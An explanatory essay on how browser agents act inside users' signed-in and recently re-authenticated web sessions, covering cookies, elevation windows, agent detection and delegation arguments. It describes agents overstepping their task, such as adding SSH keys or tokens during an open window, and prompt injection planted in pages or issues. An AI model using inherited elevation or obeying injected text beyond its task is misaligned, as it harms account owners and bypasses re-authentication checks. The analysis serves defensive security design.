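# Browser agents in signed-in and recently re-authenticated web sessions

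## Web sessions, re-authentication and browser agents

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a user's task. Some tasks, such as comparing prices, need only the public web. For others, such as paying an invoice or adding a colleague to a project, the agent has to act in the user's signed-in account.

Developers designed website logins for a person at the keyboard. A website typically checks identity once, at login, and afterwards treats every request from the same browser as the user's own. Before a sensitive change, such as a new password or a new access key, many websites require the user to prove their identity again, then allow further sensitive changes for some time without another check. A browser agent may start work after the user has logged in, and perhaps minutes after the user has passed the second check.

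### Session cookies

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, is mostly stateless, meaning it has no built-in way to link one request to the one before. Cookies add that link, and *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025) specifies how. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes the internet's protocols, has approved the text as a Proposed Standard, according to the IETF's *Protocol Action* notice. After a login, the service (the website or application that holds the account and decides whether to allow a request) sends the browser a short string, such as SID=31d4d96e407aad42. The browser stores the string and returns it with later requests to that service. The service uses the string to look up a record showing whose account this is. The session is the resulting state, in which the service treats each request as coming from a signed-in user.

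The service therefore checks each request by looking up the string, and if it matches a live session, the request counts as the user's. *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), bases a session entirely on possession of a secret. The service generates a secret of at least 64 bits when the user logs in, and any software that can present that secret, or prove that it has it, can continue the session. NIST adds that cookies are not authenticators. They carry forward the result of an earlier login and don't show who or what is operating the browser now.

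A service could instead ask for the password on every request. NIST advises against this because people who face constant prompts find workarounds, such as software that remembers the secret and enters it for them, and a login then no longer shows that anyone meant to log in. Services therefore let sessions last, and Bingler and colleagues give two weeks as a reasonable life for a typical session identifier. NIST requires a limit on a session's total length and a limit on inactivity, and any activity in the session resets the inactivity limit. An agent's clicks count as activity, so a working agent can keep open a session that would otherwise have lapsed while its user was away.

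Security engineers call the permission in a cookie *ambient authority*, because the browser attaches the cookie to requests regardless of what caused them. According to Bingler and colleagues, the weakness is that the web address designates what a request acts on while the cookie authorizes it, and the two may come from different parties.

Cookie theft is the best-known way to abuse a signed-in session. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) describe malware that copies a browser's existing cookies, or those from the user's next login, and sends them to an attacker, who can then enter the account without a password. They argue that once such malware is running, no software-only measure reliably stops the copying. Google's remedy is to make the copies useless. Chrome creates a key in the computer's security chip, where nobody can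 export it, and the service issues fresh short-lived cookies only when Chrome proves that it holds the key. In May 2026 Google switched this on by default for users of Workspace, its office suite, in Chrome on Windows (Google, *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026). The method is aimed at thieves who use the cookies on a different machine. It does not constrain an agent that runs in the user's own Chrome, because that browser can already use the key.

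### Re-authentication and the elevation window

Stolen cookies and unattended computers are both reasons to check identity a second time. The *Authentication Cheat Sheet* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) gives the example of someone who forgets to log out of a public computer, leaving the account open to the next person who uses it. If that person can change the password without knowing the old one, the owner may lose the account for good. OWASP therefore advises services to require the current credentials before changing a password or email address, or before shipping a purchase to a new address. This also helps against forged requests, in which a hostile page makes the user's browser submit something to another site.

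Re-authentication means proving identity again while already signed in, with a password, a one-time code, a biometric or a passkey (a cryptographic key that the user typically unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN). The permission this gives the session is called elevation, and the elevation window is the period in which the service allows sensitive actions without asking again.

The developers of GLPI, an open-source application for managing an organization's IT equipment, have documented one such mechanism down to its variable names. In GLPI's *Re-authentication (“sudo mode”)*, a request for a sensitive page sets off these steps:

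1. GLPI checks whether the account has the right to do this at all. Re-authentication never adds a right that the account lacks.
2. It looks in the session record for an expiry time. If there is none, or the time has passed, GLPI saves the request, along with any form data, and shows a prompt.
3. The user supplies a password or code.
4. GLPI writes a new expiry time, 15 minutes ahead, into the session record and replays the saved request, so the user lands on the page they asked for.

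For 15 minutes after a user re-authenticates, GLPI checks only the elapsed time before allowing a sensitive request. A sensitive request at time *t* goes through if *t* − *r* < *L*, where *r* is the time of the last successful re-authentication and *L* is the limit. Logging in does not start this 15-minute period, so the first sensitive action of a session always brings up the re-authentication prompt.

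Services differ in *L* and in what resets the timer. GLPI fixes the window at 15 minutes, and activity does not extend it. The code-hosting site GitHub allows two hours, and every sensitive action within that time resets the timer, according to GitHub's *Sudo mode*. Suppose a user re-authenticates at 9:00 and performs sensitive actions at 9:05 and 10:45. Under GLPI's rule, the window closes at 9:15, so the user must re-authenticate for the second action. Under GitHub's rule, the window is still open at 10:45, and the second action extends it to 12:45. A sensitive action every hour or so would keep the window open without anyone typing a password again.

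The window also covers far more than the action that opened it. GitHub's list of protected actions includes adding an SSH key (which lets a computer connect to the account's code), creating access tokens, inviting members to an organization, viewing recovery codes and deleting the account. After a user confirms a password to edit one setting, GitHub doesn't prompt for any of these actions until the window closes.

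Many services rely on a separate identity provider for login, as when a website lets users sign in with an account they hold elsewhere. *OpenID Connect Core 1.0*, the OpenID Foundation's common standard for such logins, defines two fields that help a service check how recently the user authenticated. The service can send *max_age*, the maximum number of seconds allowed since the user last actively authenticated. If more time has passed, the provider must try to authenticate the user again, and a value of zero requests a new login every time. When the service sends *max_age*, the provider's signed reply includes *auth_time*, the time of the last authentication, and the service should request a new login if that was too long ago. This check matters because, as NIST points out, the user's session at the provider may still be open after the one at the service has expired, and the provider could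 then confirm the user's identity without asking the user anything.

In each of these schemes, later requests depend on a time. GLPI does tie one proof of identity to one request, since it saves the request that triggered the prompt and replays it afterwards. But a request that arrives ten minutes later has no proof of its own, and succeeds because the time stored in the session record has not yet expired.

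GLPI's developers acknowledge gaps in this design. A user with no password or code available gets a bare confirmation button that always succeeds, without any identity check. The developers also warn about hostile scripts that an attacker runs in the user's browser. Such a script cannot open an elevation window because it lacks the password, but it can act during a window that the user has opened. Their warning is about a conventional web attack, but it also applies to any software that issues requests from within an elevated session, including software that the user installed on purpose.

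### How a browser agent works

A browser agent runs in a loop, which *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) divides into three steps. First, a framework, the program around the model, converts the current page into a form the model can process. Second, the model returns one or more actions: navigate to an address, click, type, or finish. Third, the framework executes them in a browser. The page changes and the loop repeats. The user gives the task once, at the start.

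Suppose a user asks an agent to add a contractor to a project. The framework passes the project's home page to the model, and the model returns a click on "Members". The browser requests the members page and attaches the session cookie, just as it would if the user had clicked. Two or three turns later, the model fills in the contractor's address and submits the form. If the service protects that action and no elevation window is open, a password prompt appears, and the agent can't continue unless it has the password or the user steps in. If a window is open, the form goes through with no prompt to indicate to the model that the service treats the action as sensitive.

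The service receives a valid session. South (2025) observes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. South contrasts this with delegation, where an agent proves which permissions it holds on someone's behalf and stays identifiable as a separate party. Services can already build similar controls into their APIs, the interfaces they offer to other programs, but an agent that operates the visible website bypasses those controls.

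One risk for browser agents is *prompt injection*, which is text in a page or message that an agent wrongly takes as an instruction. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that developers may never be able to remove this weakness completely, because language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text with no firm boundary between them.

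A *confused deputy* is a program that uses one party's authority to carry out another party's instructions. The name comes from Hardy's account of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. Callers could choose the name of the compiler's output file, and when one entered the billing file's name, the compiler overwrote it. A browser agent can become a confused deputy by using the authority of the user's session to follow instructions from a web page.

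Websites have long blocked forged requests by checking that a submission comes from their own form. Hossen notes that this check does not help here, because the agent opens and submits the genuine form. In experiments, misleading text has caused agents to do this. Even without an attacker, an agent that misreads its task, or interprets a broad request more broadly than the user meant, sends the same kind of request with the same cookie.

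### Shared and separate sessions

An agent's reach depends first on whose cookies it has. A *shared-session agent* works in the user's everyday browser profile, often as an extension or a side panel, and can use every login in that profile. Much of the appeal is that the user does not have to sign in again. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with AI assistants in early 2026. All seven could read the signed-in version of pages, though ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode did so only if logged in. The agent also gets any elevation, because the service attaches it to the session the agent is using. If the user typed a password at 9:00 to replace a lost key, an agent that begins an unrelated task at 9:10 starts with elevated access.

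A *separate-session agent* uses a browser that keeps its own cookies, on a remote machine or elsewhere on the user's computer. This browser starts signed out of every service. When a task requires an account, the agent pauses for a *handback*, in which the user takes control of the agent's browser, logs in and returns control. The browser then holds sessions only for the services where the user chose to log in, and elevation in the user's own browser does not carry over. If a service requires re-authentication, the agent may need another handback. The elevated window that follows belongs to the agent's session, and how much the agent can do in it again depends on how the service times the window.

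With either design, a service can receive a sensitive request in an elevated session that an agent is operating. When people did their own clicking, a service could usually assume that a person had authorized such a request, since whoever had typed the password was probably still at the keyboard. Time limits of 15 minutes or two hours were guesses at how long that would stay true. NIST already rejects a similar assumption about access tokens, the credentials that let an application reach a service on a user's behalf. Without other signals, a service must not take a token as evidence that the user is present. Once an agent can use an elevated cookie session, that session is weak evidence of the user's presence for the same reason. A person entered the password at 9:00, but whether that authorized the request at 9:10 depends on whether authorization must be for this task and this exact action,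 and must end when the action is done.

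## What counts as a human act

A human act is a step that only a person took and that authorizes one particular action. Whether a password, a touch or a click qualifies depends on what it is evidence of. A service can have good evidence that someone was there without knowing who it was, or know who it was but not what they meant to do.

### Presence, verification and intent

Passkeys and security keys follow *Web Authentication* (2026), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) specification. In its terms, an authenticator is the device or software that holds the user's key and signs replies to a service. The authenticator can check for a user in two ways before signing.

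A *test of user presence*, typically a touch, gives a yes or no. A yes means only that someone touched the device, whether the owner or a colleague. *User verification* asks for something that distinguishes one user from another, such as a fingerprint, a PIN or a password. The authenticator makes this check itself and sends the service a flag with the result, so the service never receives the fingerprint. It doesn't receive a name either. Two verified logins with one key indicate that the same user performed both, but W3C warns that this "user" may be several people, since some devices let more than one person enroll a fingerprint or share a PIN.

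Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a login shows *authentication intent* if the user must respond explicitly to each request. Pressing a button on a security key and typing a one-time code both qualify. The purpose is to make it harder for malware to use an authenticator without its owner's knowledge. A face scan may not qualify, because a phone's camera can capture the user's face while the user is doing something else. In that case, NIST requires a further step, such as tapping a button. Unlocking the phone doesn't qualify either, so the user has to present the fingerprint or PIN again for the login.

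Even if the user meant to authenticate, the signed reply usually doesn't show whether they meant the change that comes next. In the standard exchange, the browser collects the type of operation, a random challenge from the service and the website's address, and the authenticator signs over them. None of these describes the change. Unless the service links the challenge to one action, a touch in answer to "Confirm it's you" produces the same kind of reply whether the next request renames a project or deletes it.

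W3C's term for the stronger idea is *user consent*, which means that the user agrees with what they are being asked, and includes reading and understanding the prompt. The specification treats a touch or fingerprint as a common way to indicate consent, but an authenticator can detect the touch and not whether the person understood.

### Why a click in a page is weak evidence of a person

Browsers once gave web pages a fairly useful way to recognize a user's click. In 2015, Chrome's developers added a label called *isTrusted* to each event, such as a click or a key press. The label is true when a user action generated the event and false when a script created it (Buchanan, 2015, *Intent to Implement and Ship*). The developers wanted it mainly for browser extensions such as Password Alert, which needed to distinguish the user's events from those created by a script in the page.

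Extensions cannot ordinarily produce trusted events. In *Add support for emitting isTrusted=true events from the chrome extension content script*, Daniel complained that every mouse and keyboard event from an extension's scripts is marked untrusted, which makes it hard to build alternative input methods. The exception is Chrome's debugging interface. A reply to Srol, a developer who wanted an extension to imitate a user's clicks, explains that an extension can attach the debugger to a tab and send it a mouse command, which produces a trusted event.

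Browser agents commonly work through this interface. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) report in *FP-Agent* that the tools that carry out an agent's clicks and typing are wrappers around either the debugging interface or an automation framework. Developers built such frameworks largely to test websites, and tests are more useful if the browser responds as it would to a person, so the frameworks have become better at imitating human input. Since version 147, Firefox's automation has sent mouse events at the level of the browser window's own input handling instead of creating them inside the page. The developer whimboo wrote in *Send async "mouse" events at the widget level instead of synthesized DOM* that the reason was to get closer to what an actual user would do.

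A browser can also set a flag that lets a page detect that software is controlling the browser. But shekyan (2019), in *[Proposal] Synthetic user events dispatched from isolated worlds*, pointed out that most browsers at that time set it only for WebDriver, an automation protocol. An agent that used another protocol or method could leave the flag off.

A visitor's behavior can still help a page distinguish an agent from a person. Wang and colleagues built a test website and had seven agents, including ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome, book flights, shop and post in a forum. The researchers ran 1,000 trials per agent and collected 546 recordings from 56 students doing the same tasks. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated the visitors well, while technical details of the browser did so poorly because several agents ran in browsers that looked alike. Some agents pasted text where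 a person would type it, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. The resulting classifier detected all seven agents, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, a large web-security company, detected one.

So websites have some ability to detect agents, at least for now. The researchers acknowledge that future agents may behave more like people, and their experiment compared visits made entirely by an agent with visits made entirely by a person. In a shared session the two take turns, so a detector would have to notice when control passes between them. This may be possible, since the classifier could work from short stretches of activity. But even a perfect detector would only establish who clicked, not whether the user had asked for that click.

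### Dialogs drawn by the operating system

An operating system's fingerprint or PIN dialog is better evidence because it lies outside the web page. A script in the page can trigger the dialog and receive the result, but it can't press the buttons or handle the key. Clicks that automation sends to a browser tab don't reach the dialog either. This boundary holds as long as the dialog ignores input from other software, the agent's program has no special privileges on the machine, and the key sits in an authenticator that really checks for a person.

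The first two conditions matter because some agents operate the whole desktop. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can see and operate Mac applications once the user grants it permission to record the screen and use the accessibility controls. According to OpenAI's guide to the feature, *Computer Use*, Codex can also work in pages where the user is already signed in, but it cannot authenticate as an administrator or approve the Mac's security and privacy prompts, so a person must do both.

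Before January 2026, remote-control and automation tools could enter credentials into Windows login dialogs. Microsoft treats this as a security vulnerability and fixed it in an update that month. The dialogs now accept input only from trusted local sources, which Microsoft (2026) lists as the physical keyboard, accessibility programs with a special privilege, and programs running as administrator. An agent in either of the last two groups could therefore still type into the dialog. It would need to know the PIN and could not pass a fingerprint check, but it could easily click "Yes" in a dialog that requires nothing else.

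Owners can also choose to let an agent cross this boundary. In May 2026 OpenAI let Codex keep working on a locked Mac. Besides the usual permissions, this requires a plug-in that takes part in the Mac's unlocking procedure, according to heise's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state*. Activity on a Mac set up this way is no longer a sign that someone has just unlocked it. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reports that Codex still cannot act on administrator prompts.

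Apple's most protected check for a human act bypasses the operating system. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link from a button to the Secure Enclave, the separate processor that guards the device's keys. To approve an Apple Pay purchase with a face scan, the user double-presses the phone's side button. Apple designed the link so that even software with full control of the operating system cannot fake the press. Daring Fireball's *‘Secure Intent’ on Apple Devices* (2021) argues that an on-screen button would have been weaker, because anything on the screen is only as secure as the system that draws it. This view is stricter than NIST's, which allows a software button to establish intent.

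Even this link protects only the button press. The request that prompts the press still appears on an ordinary screen, and if software has altered that request, the person pressing the button may approve something they did not intend.

For automated testing, W3C specifies *virtual authenticators*, programs that imitate a security key. The tester sets in advance whether the simulated user consents (the default is yes) and whether verification succeeds. A virtual authenticator can't use the key in someone's phone, and a service accepts only keys registered to the account. But if automation software reaches an account during an open elevation window, and the service lets anyone in that window register a new key, the software could register a virtual one. It could then answer every later fingerprint request with a signed confirmation, without a person involved. A service can guard against this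 by asking for attestation, a signed statement of what kind of authenticator made the key.

### The four tests

Strong evidence of a person is therefore only part of what a human act requires. A step counts as one if it passes four tests:

1. **Person.** A person took the step, and software did not take it for them.
2. **Task.** The person took it for the task now under way.
3. **Action.** The person approved the exact action that the service then carries out, down to which key, which recipient or what amount.
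4. **Expiry.** The permission ends when that action is done.

The following example passes all four tests. An agent is about to add an access key to a project. The service shows the user a dialog that names the key and the project. The user reads it and touches the fingerprint sensor. The service then adds that key, and would ask again before adding another.

User presence and user verification checks only help establish that a person was involved. NIST's authentication intent adds that the person meant to log in, but not that they approved the task or the specific action. How long an approval lasts depends on the service, so a user can read everything carefully, approve exactly the right change and still leave behind a permission that something else can use.

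The tests are strict and are meant for actions that services already require re-authentication for, where a mistake can make someone lose their account. Most of what people do online would fail the tests, but this does no harm because tasks such as sorting a list of invoices don't need a human act.

### Hard cases

A user types a password to replace a lost key, and ten minutes later an agent invites a new member to the same organization. As approval for the invitation, the password entry passes only the person test. The user typed it for a different task and a different action, and the permission should have ended once the key was replaced. If both changes were part of one task, such as "replace my key and invite Ana", the entry would also pass the task test, but the user still wouldn't have approved the address the agent enters for Ana. The key replacement is nearly a human act, but it too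 fails the expiry test, which is why the invitation goes through.

**A person approves without reading.** The dialog may have named the right action, and a person pressed the button, but the step fails the action test because they approved whatever was there. An unread approval is poor evidence of what the user meant. People are commonly held to contracts they signed unread, but that concerns who should bear a loss, not what the signer meant.

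A service can't observe whether a user has thought about a request before approving it, but its design can make careless approval more or less likely. NIST has already ruled out one design, in which users received a request on their phone, were supposed to compare a code on it with one on the computer, and then tapped to approve. Users could often tap without comparing, and attackers exploited this by repeatedly sending requests until someone approved one to make them stop. NIST now requires the user to transfer the code from one device to the other. Choosing it from a short list isn't enough, since the user might guess. The transfer shows that the person is taking part in the login, but not that they have read what the login is for. Agents will probably add to the problem. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests and to start approving them by reflex.

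**A person asks the agent to "finish the setup".** The user typed this instruction about the present task, but it doesn't identify an action. Finishing a project's setup might mean choosing a name or creating a token that gives outside software access to the code. South contrasts such loose instructions with the clicks and forms of ordinary software, where each input clearly records what the user asked for. With an agent, the model has to infer from the wording how much the user has permitted.

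A more exact instruction, such as "Add the key on my desktop to the Alder project, read-only", describes one action and could pass the action test if the agent carries it out faithfully. The service cannot check whether the agent did so, because it never received the instruction and cannot compare it with the request.

**A person types a code because the agent asked for it.** This is a clear example of authentication intent under NIST's definition, since the user responded explicitly to a request. It can still fail the action test, because the user knows only what the agent says the code is for. If a hostile page has misled the agent, the agent might ask for a code "to finish signing in" when the code will actually authorize a change to the recovery address. The underlying weakness, as NIST notes, is that typing a code by hand does not bind it to a particular session, so an impostor who obtains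 the code can relay it and log in. If the agent reads the code from the user's email instead of asking, the step fails the person test as well.

The service could fix this case by sending the code directly to the user, not through the agent, in a message that names the pending change. The user could then notice that the agent's description of the change differs from the service's.

### The argument from delegation

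There is a serious argument that these tests demand too much. People hand over tasks so that they don't have to attend to each step, and someone who asks an agent to do a job has arguably agreed to whatever the job takes, including the use of an elevation window that happens to be open. Set out in full, it runs:

1. By assigning the task, the user authorized the agent to act for them.
2. Authorizing a task authorizes the steps needed to complete it.
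3. Using the open elevation window is one of those steps.
4. The elevation is the user's to lend, because the user opened the window.
5. Therefore the user has already consented to the agent's use of the window.

On this argument, the user consented to the later action by instructing the agent, not by typing the password earlier. That makes the argument harder to dismiss.

*Authorizing the agent.* The user did authorize the agent to do something. But South argues that a system must capture the user's intent to delegate specific permissions, and an agent using the user's cookie gives the service no record of that delegation. This objection is only partly right, because someone can really authorize an assistant without telling the bank. The bank then has nothing to rely on when a request arrives.

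A user who asks an agent to do a task must be authorizing some of the steps, because a user who had to approve each one would be better off doing the task alone and would soon approve by reflex. But the request doesn't authorize every step, just as asking a friend to get a parcel from a locked office doesn't authorize them to have new keys cut. A reasonable rule is that the request covers the steps the user could have foreseen. The agent could then open pages, fill in forms, and perhaps submit the invitation the user asked for, but not create an access token the user has never heard of.

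The premise that the agent needs the open window rests on a confusion between the sensitive action and the missing check. The task may well require the agent to add a key, but it doesn't require the agent to do so without a password prompt. If the user had started the same task after the window closed, the service would have asked for a password, the user would have entered it, and the agent would have finished. The open window saved a few seconds. Whether it was open depended on what the user had been doing earlier, and it would be odd if that changed what the user had consented to.

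The service granted elevated access to someone who had just proved their identity, partly to protect the account from other people using the same browser. It is doubtful that the user can lend this access to an agent without the service having any say. Even if they can, they would be lending far more than the task needs. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, describe a basic constraint that the set of permitted actions must narrow each time someone delegates authority. But an agent that inherits elevated access on GitHub to add one key can also delete the account. Many users also won't know that they are lending anything. Consent in W3C's sense includes reading and understanding a prompt, and no prompt appears while the elevated access lasts.

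The argument does hold when a user knows about the window and spells out the action, for example by saying, "I've just confirmed my password, so go ahead and add this key to this project." That instruction comes from a person, belongs to the task and names the action. The only remaining test is expiry, and on GitHub the agent would keep the window open for another two hours by using it to add the key.

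## Agents that share the user's browser and its elevation window

A browser profile holds a user's cookies, saved passwords, history and settings, so an agent inherits the user's elevation only if it works in that profile. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) examines eight agents and reports that some work in the user's primary profile. Others, such as the open-source agent Browser Use, do not. Browser Use opens the user's installed copy of Chrome with a separate profile, so it doesn't inherit the user's logins.

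### Three ways into the user's profile

A browser's maker can build an agent into it, as Google has done with auto browse, a feature of Gemini in Chrome. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the feature can access the same sites as the user, including those where the user is signed in. Google offers it to subscribers on two paid plans. It reached Android phones in the United States in August 2026, according to Android Authority's *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (2026).

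Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can use auto browse in the user's own Chrome or work in a fresh remote browser, where a task stops at a login page until the user takes over. If the user shuts the laptop during a local task, Spark may finish it remotely. The task can therefore start with the user's logins and any elevation they carry, then continue without either.

Perplexity's Comet is a browser with a built-in agent. Ukani and colleagues note that Perplexity intends it to replace the user's default browser. The agent has every login the user uses if they make that switch, but only the logins they have made in Comet if they open it occasionally.

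OpenAI's Atlas, a similar browser, let users run its agent in logged-in or logged-out mode. In logged-in mode, the agent used the sites where the user was signed in. In logged-out mode, it used no existing cookies and entered no account without specific approval, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. It therefore inherited no elevation in that mode. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026, and moved its agent features into ChatGPT and Codex, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.

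Claude in Chrome, which earlier studies call Claude for Chrome, is an extension that adds an agent to the user's existing browser. It is available on Anthropic's paid plans. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome* states that Claude shares the browser's login state and can access any site where the user is signed in. The extension asks for Chrome's debugger permission, which lets software produce clicks that pages accept as trusted. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains that the extension also puts Claude's tabs in a colored group so that users can tell them from their own. The group only affects how tabs are displayed, and a site receives the same cookies from Claude's tabs as from the user's.

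ChatGPT's desktop app has one plugin for each kind of session. The Browser plugin opens a browser inside the app, with its own cookies. The Chrome plugin works in the user's regular Chrome, including on signed-in sites, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. The Chrome plugin relies on OpenAI's Codex Chrome extension. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* says that Codex can switch between tools as a task requires and will use Chrome when it needs a login. So the tasks done in the shared session are mostly those that involve an account.

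A desktop agent can also attach to a browser that is already running. Google publishes a small server program, Chrome DevTools MCP, through which coding agents control Chrome by way of its debugging interface. By default the program starts Chrome with a profile of its own. Since December 2025 it has also been able to join the user's live browser, and Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) describes how:

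1. The user turns on remote debugging in Chrome, which is off by default.
2. The server program asks Chrome for a connection.
3. Chrome shows a dialog, and the user clicks "Allow". This happens for every new connection.
4. While the connection lasts, Chrome displays a banner stating that automated test software is controlling it.

The agent can then reach all the data in the profile, including open tabs, stored data and cookies. Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* recommends this for pages behind a login, where the user signs in and then asks the agent to take over. The user clicks "Allow", perhaps with that task in mind, without approving a specific action, and the agent gains access to every account in the profile for as long as the connection lasts.

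### What the service receives

A lawsuit produced a detailed public account of how a shared-session agent's requests travel. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet's agent, the Assistant, which could shop on Amazon for its users. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with four other organizations in support of Perplexity, separates Comet into a browser, the Assistant inside it, and AI models on Perplexity's servers. A task on Amazon goes like this:

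1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon, attaches the session cookie and displays the result.
2. The Assistant reads the displayed page.
3. It sends the user's instruction and information about the page to Perplexity's servers, where a model chooses the next step.
4. The browser carries out that step. If this calls for another page, the browser requests it from Amazon as before.

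Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon. Amazon receives the same cookie from the same computer and network address as when the user clicks. According to 9to5Google (2026), Auto browse divides the work similarly, running a model in the cloud and carrying out the actions on the user's device.

An agent could announce itself in the user-agent string, a line of text that browsers send to websites with the browser's name. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to add a label for its Assistant that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Wang and colleagues point out that many agents run in browsers built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and so have generic strings. Those that run locally also connect from home networks, so neither the string nor the IP address distinguishes them from a person.

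Other evidence can distinguish agents from human users, as the differences in typing and mouse movement showed. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined such behavior with details of the network connection. They recorded six agent systems, human visitors and conventional web crawlers on a test website. A simple classifier identified every type correctly from request timing, encryption settings, request headers and behavior on the page. After only three requests, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false identifications, was above 60%.

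That result probably overstates what a service could do about a shared session. Some of the strongest clues came from the agents' own browsers, such as a version of Chrome with no visible window, or headers that broke rules ordinary browsers follow. An agent in the user's everyday Chrome should leave fewer of these clues, because the user's browser writes the headers. Mouse movements and key presses would remain, and these distinguished Claude from Gemini, whose network traffic was almost identical. A determined service could therefore catch many agents, but the documented rules for elevation at GLPI and GitHub depend on elapsed time and don't use such evidence.

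The service's records also don't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet*, a warning to organizations about the browser, predicts that auditors will attribute the agent's actions to the human user.

On August 4, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had kept the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser off Amazon. The federal anti-hacking statute punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization. The judges held that the agent is a tool, and that the user, not Perplexity, was the one accessing Amazon. They kept the ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman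 asks whether Amazon could now bring its legal claims against users instead.

Google's help page likewise says that users are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including mistakes and unexpected purchases. Such rules assign responsibility for an action without establishing whether the user approved it.

### From 10:00 to 10:20

Suppose a developer replaces a GitHub deploy key, which gives a server access to one project's code. GitHub's list of protected actions doesn't name deploy keys, but the list isn't exhaustive, so assume that this change brings up the prompt. The developer enters a password at 10:00 and replaces the key. The window now runs until 12:00.

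At 10:20 the developer asks an agent in the same browser profile to summarize the project's open issues, the bug reports and requests that people have posted. The agent needs only to read. But its requests carry the cookie of an elevated session, and as far as the developer's own rights in each project and organization extend, GitHub would allow all of the following without a new prompt:

| Part of GitHub | What the agent could do at 10:20 |
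|---|---|
| Account | Add an SSH key, change an email address, authorize an outside application, delete the account |
| Developer settings | Create an access token, revoke all tokens, generate or remove an application's secret, transfer an application |
| Webhooks (automatic messages to another server) | Create, edit or delete them, view past messages and send them again |
| Organization | Invite or add members, change team roles, change whether members must use two-factor authentication |
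| Rulesets (limits on how people may change the code) | Create or modify them |
| Recovery codes | View, download, print or replace them |

GitHub treats several of these actions as sensitive because each could let a new person or system into the account. That access can outlast the elevation, so the time limit reduces the damage less than it seems to. The elevation ends at 12:00, but an SSH key that the agent adds at 10:20 works until someone removes it, and a new webhook keeps sending messages to its address. A copied recovery code is useful until the developer replaces the set.

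The agent will most likely do none of this and just write its summary, but the issues it reads could lead it to act. An issue might complain that deployment fails because a key is missing, and the agent could add one to help. On a public project, strangers can also post issues, and one of them could plant an instruction for the agent. If the window were closed, a password prompt would stop the agent. At 10:20 the window is open because of a key change unrelated to the issues, so no prompt appears.

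A careful developer who has replaced the key by 10:01 might want to end the window then, but GitHub's guide describes no way to do so. In an old forum thread, *How to exit "sudo" mode?*, sos4nt asked for this and was told that nobody could end the mode by hand. A way to end it early would not be hard to provide. *Sudo mode*, a guide from the address-data company Geocodio, describes a 60-minute window and a menu item that closes it early.

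Some GitHub accounts have no elevation window, which is worse. When an enterprise manages its employees' accounts, GitHub stores no credentials for them, so only the user who set up the enterprise is asked to re-authenticate. An agent in an employee's session could therefore take a protected action at any time without a prompt, unless the enterprise has added GitHub's new check through its own identity provider.

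### How often a window is open

The developer's request fell inside the window by chance, and the size of that chance is easy to estimate. Let *W* be the length of a window and *G* the mean time between the end of one window and the start of the next. An average cycle lasts *W* + *G*, and the window is open for *W* of it, so the share of time with a window open is

*W* / (*W* + *G*).

If the elevation window lasts two hours and the mean gap between windows is six hours, an agent that starts at a random moment has a 2/8, or 25%, chance of starting with elevated access. If the service shortened the window to 15 minutes and the user still re-authenticated every eight hours, the chance would be about 3%.

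People don't start agents at random times, which makes an agent more likely to run while an elevation window is open. Someone who re-authenticates once a day has a two-hour window open for only 8% of the day. But if that window and all of the agent's tasks fall within the same eight working hours, the window is open for 25% of the time when the agent might run.

An agent can also gain elevation partway through a task, because a user who re-authenticates in one tab of a shared session elevates the agent working in another. Auto browse, for example, lets the user visit other sites while it works. A task of length *D* therefore overlaps an elevation window if it starts during the window or less than *D* before it. If every gap between windows is longer than *D*, the chance of overlap is (*W* + *D*) / (*W* + *G*). For a half-hour task, that is 2.5/8, or 31%.

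These figures assume a fixed window, but GitHub's documentation confirms that it restarts the timer at each sensitive action. Redmine, a project-management program, has a shorter limit but also restarts the timer, so that people can get through more administrative work without interruptions (*Feature #19851*). The length of the window is then *W* = *S* + *L*, where *S* is the time from re-authentication to the last sensitive action before the window lapses and *L* is the limit.

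The next table applies this to the developer who re-authenticated at 10:00. The last column gives the share of time an elevation window would be open if every window followed the same pattern and the gaps still averaged six hours.

| Later sensitive actions | Window closes | *W* | Share of time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12:00 | 2 hours | 25% |
| 11:30 | 13:30 | 3.5 hours | 37% |
| 11:30 and 13:00 | 15:00 | 5 hours | 45% |

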